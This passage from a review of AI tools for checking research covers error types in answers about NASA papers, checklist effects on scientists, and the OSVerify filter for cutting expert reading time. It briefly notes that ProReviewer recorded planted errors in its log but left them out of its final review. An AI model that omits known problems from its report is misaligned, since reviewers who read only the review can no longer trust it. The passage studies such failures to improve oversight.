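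| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Gives differences between test results of up to 16%, when the paper reports 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Expands "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of helicopter noise |
| Incomplete answer | Lists four ways of testing a microphone but leaves out the test conditions |
| Misread question | Asked how a type of lens is made, describes what it does |
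| Poor synthesis | Asked how a field developed over several papers, describes each paper separately |
| Formatting | Answers a simple question at great length |
| System failure | Reports that a paper gives no results, when they are in a table on page 8 |

The scientists and the developer used 49 different labels for the problems. Both used 20 of these, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. The developer's labels often concerned how the system handled text and data formats. The scientists paid more attention to scholarly quality and to whether an answer would mislead someone.

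In one case, the system described the first tests of a set of microphones but left out the main one. The developer noted that crucial information was missing. The scientist also recognised a mistake about the order of the tests, which mattered because most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from the missing test. The developer was working from the scientist's written comments, so the comparison shows how each described the errors but doesn't show which ones the developer would have found alone.

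Martin-Boyle and colleagues then recruited ten more scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each asked the system 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, then used a checklist based on the categories. Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point.

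Only one scientist noticed any invented references without the checklist, after spotting mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight found some according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. The scientists always used the checklist second, so rereading the answers may have contributed. But they found no additional invented numbers or technical terms the second time, which suggests that the increase came from the checklist's prompt to check citations.

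All of these scientists judged answers about papers they had written, which is a nearly ideal condition for finding errors. The study therefore can't show how well they would have done outside their exact specialty. Five of the ten worried that some false statements sounded plausible enough to mislead non-experts. One pointed out that a reader who didn't know a paper well could not tell that an answer had left out a whole section of it.

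The cancer papers offer a little evidence about how experts judge other people's work. When the specialists could select several reasons for a judgment, they sometimes chose opposite ones, with one calling a study's methods appropriate and another calling them inappropriate. The researchers suggest the specialists' different backgrounds may explain this, but the models also had trouble with that type of question, so its format may have been confusing.

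### How to use limited expert time

Careful checking takes time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* cites a trial in which reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper. The questionnaire for the cancer papers typically took more than two hours per paper, so three experts checking all 24 would spend over 140 hours in total. Martin-Boyle and colleagues allowed two hours for 12 answers, and the scientists found the 34-question checklist tiring.

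Reviewers can save time by having a model flag suspect passages and checking only those. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers, about five per paper. This showed how many of the flags were correct. The researchers used planted errors to measure separately what share of errors the checker caught. In everyday use, an error that the model doesn't flag stays in the paper unless someone finds it another way.

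Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reverse this arrangement for problems where models produce many solutions but few correct ones. Their system, OSVerify, discards solutions in which it confirms a serious error, and experts read the rest. OSVerify is the AI referee that found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's preprints.

OSVerify works in two steps. In the first step, a model searches the whole solution for possible errors, then divides it into two parts, divides each part again, and searches every piece with the full text still in view. In the second step, a model judges each suspected error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the share of "serious" verdicts for its worst suspected error, and the program discards the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

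The two steps are separate because judging a specific suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues measured this on the scale that Yuan and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing scores 0.5. On research problems from First Proof, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging suspected errors.

The saving in expert time depends on how rare correct solutions are. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For every correct solution they find, experts have to read an average of

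1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

solutions. The 1 is the correct solution itself, and the rest of the formula counts the flawed ones that got through. The table assumes that 5% of solutions are correct and that the filters wrongly discard 5% of those. The catch rates are the ones that Nie and colleagues measured on the First Proof problems with gpt-oss-120b.

| Filter | Flawed solutions discarded | Solutions read per correct one found |
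|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second step | 62.3% | 8.5 |

At two hours per solution, finding one correct solution would take 40 hours without a filter, 28 with the vote and 19 with OSVerify before the extra training. OSVerify also beat the vote when both could use the same number of tokens. But Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the catch rates, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new problems. They also chose fairly weak models, to imitate problems too hard for the model checking them.

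If the model doesn't suggest the real error in the first step, the second step cannot confirm it. A solution with no suspected errors gets a score of zero and passes. An expert then reads it and may still find the error, but has no hint about where to look. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition problems, OSVerify discarded about 85% of the flawed solutions. Nie and colleagues report that better judgment in the second step could hardly have improved this result, because the first step had missed the serious errors in the remaining solutions.

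A model can also find an error and then fail to report it. *ProReviewer* keeps a log as it works through a paper, and some of the planted errors appeared in the log but not in the final review. A person who reads only the review would miss them, so the full list of suspected errors is worth keeping.

The errors in these studies suggest dividing the work of review among programs, models and experts. Programs can look up references, which experts rarely check without a reminder, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend automating this check. Models can compare numbers and claims within short passages, where they did much better than in whole papers. Experts are most useful for noticing what is missing. The seven planted errors that no AI system caught were all omissions, while most of the NASA scientists noticed without help when an answer left out the main point.

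To find out how many errors a model leaves unmarked, someone has to read some of the work it has passed. Two experts did this with 18 of Claude's proofs of Euclid's propositions. Reading a random sample uses up some of the time saved by having the model filter the work.
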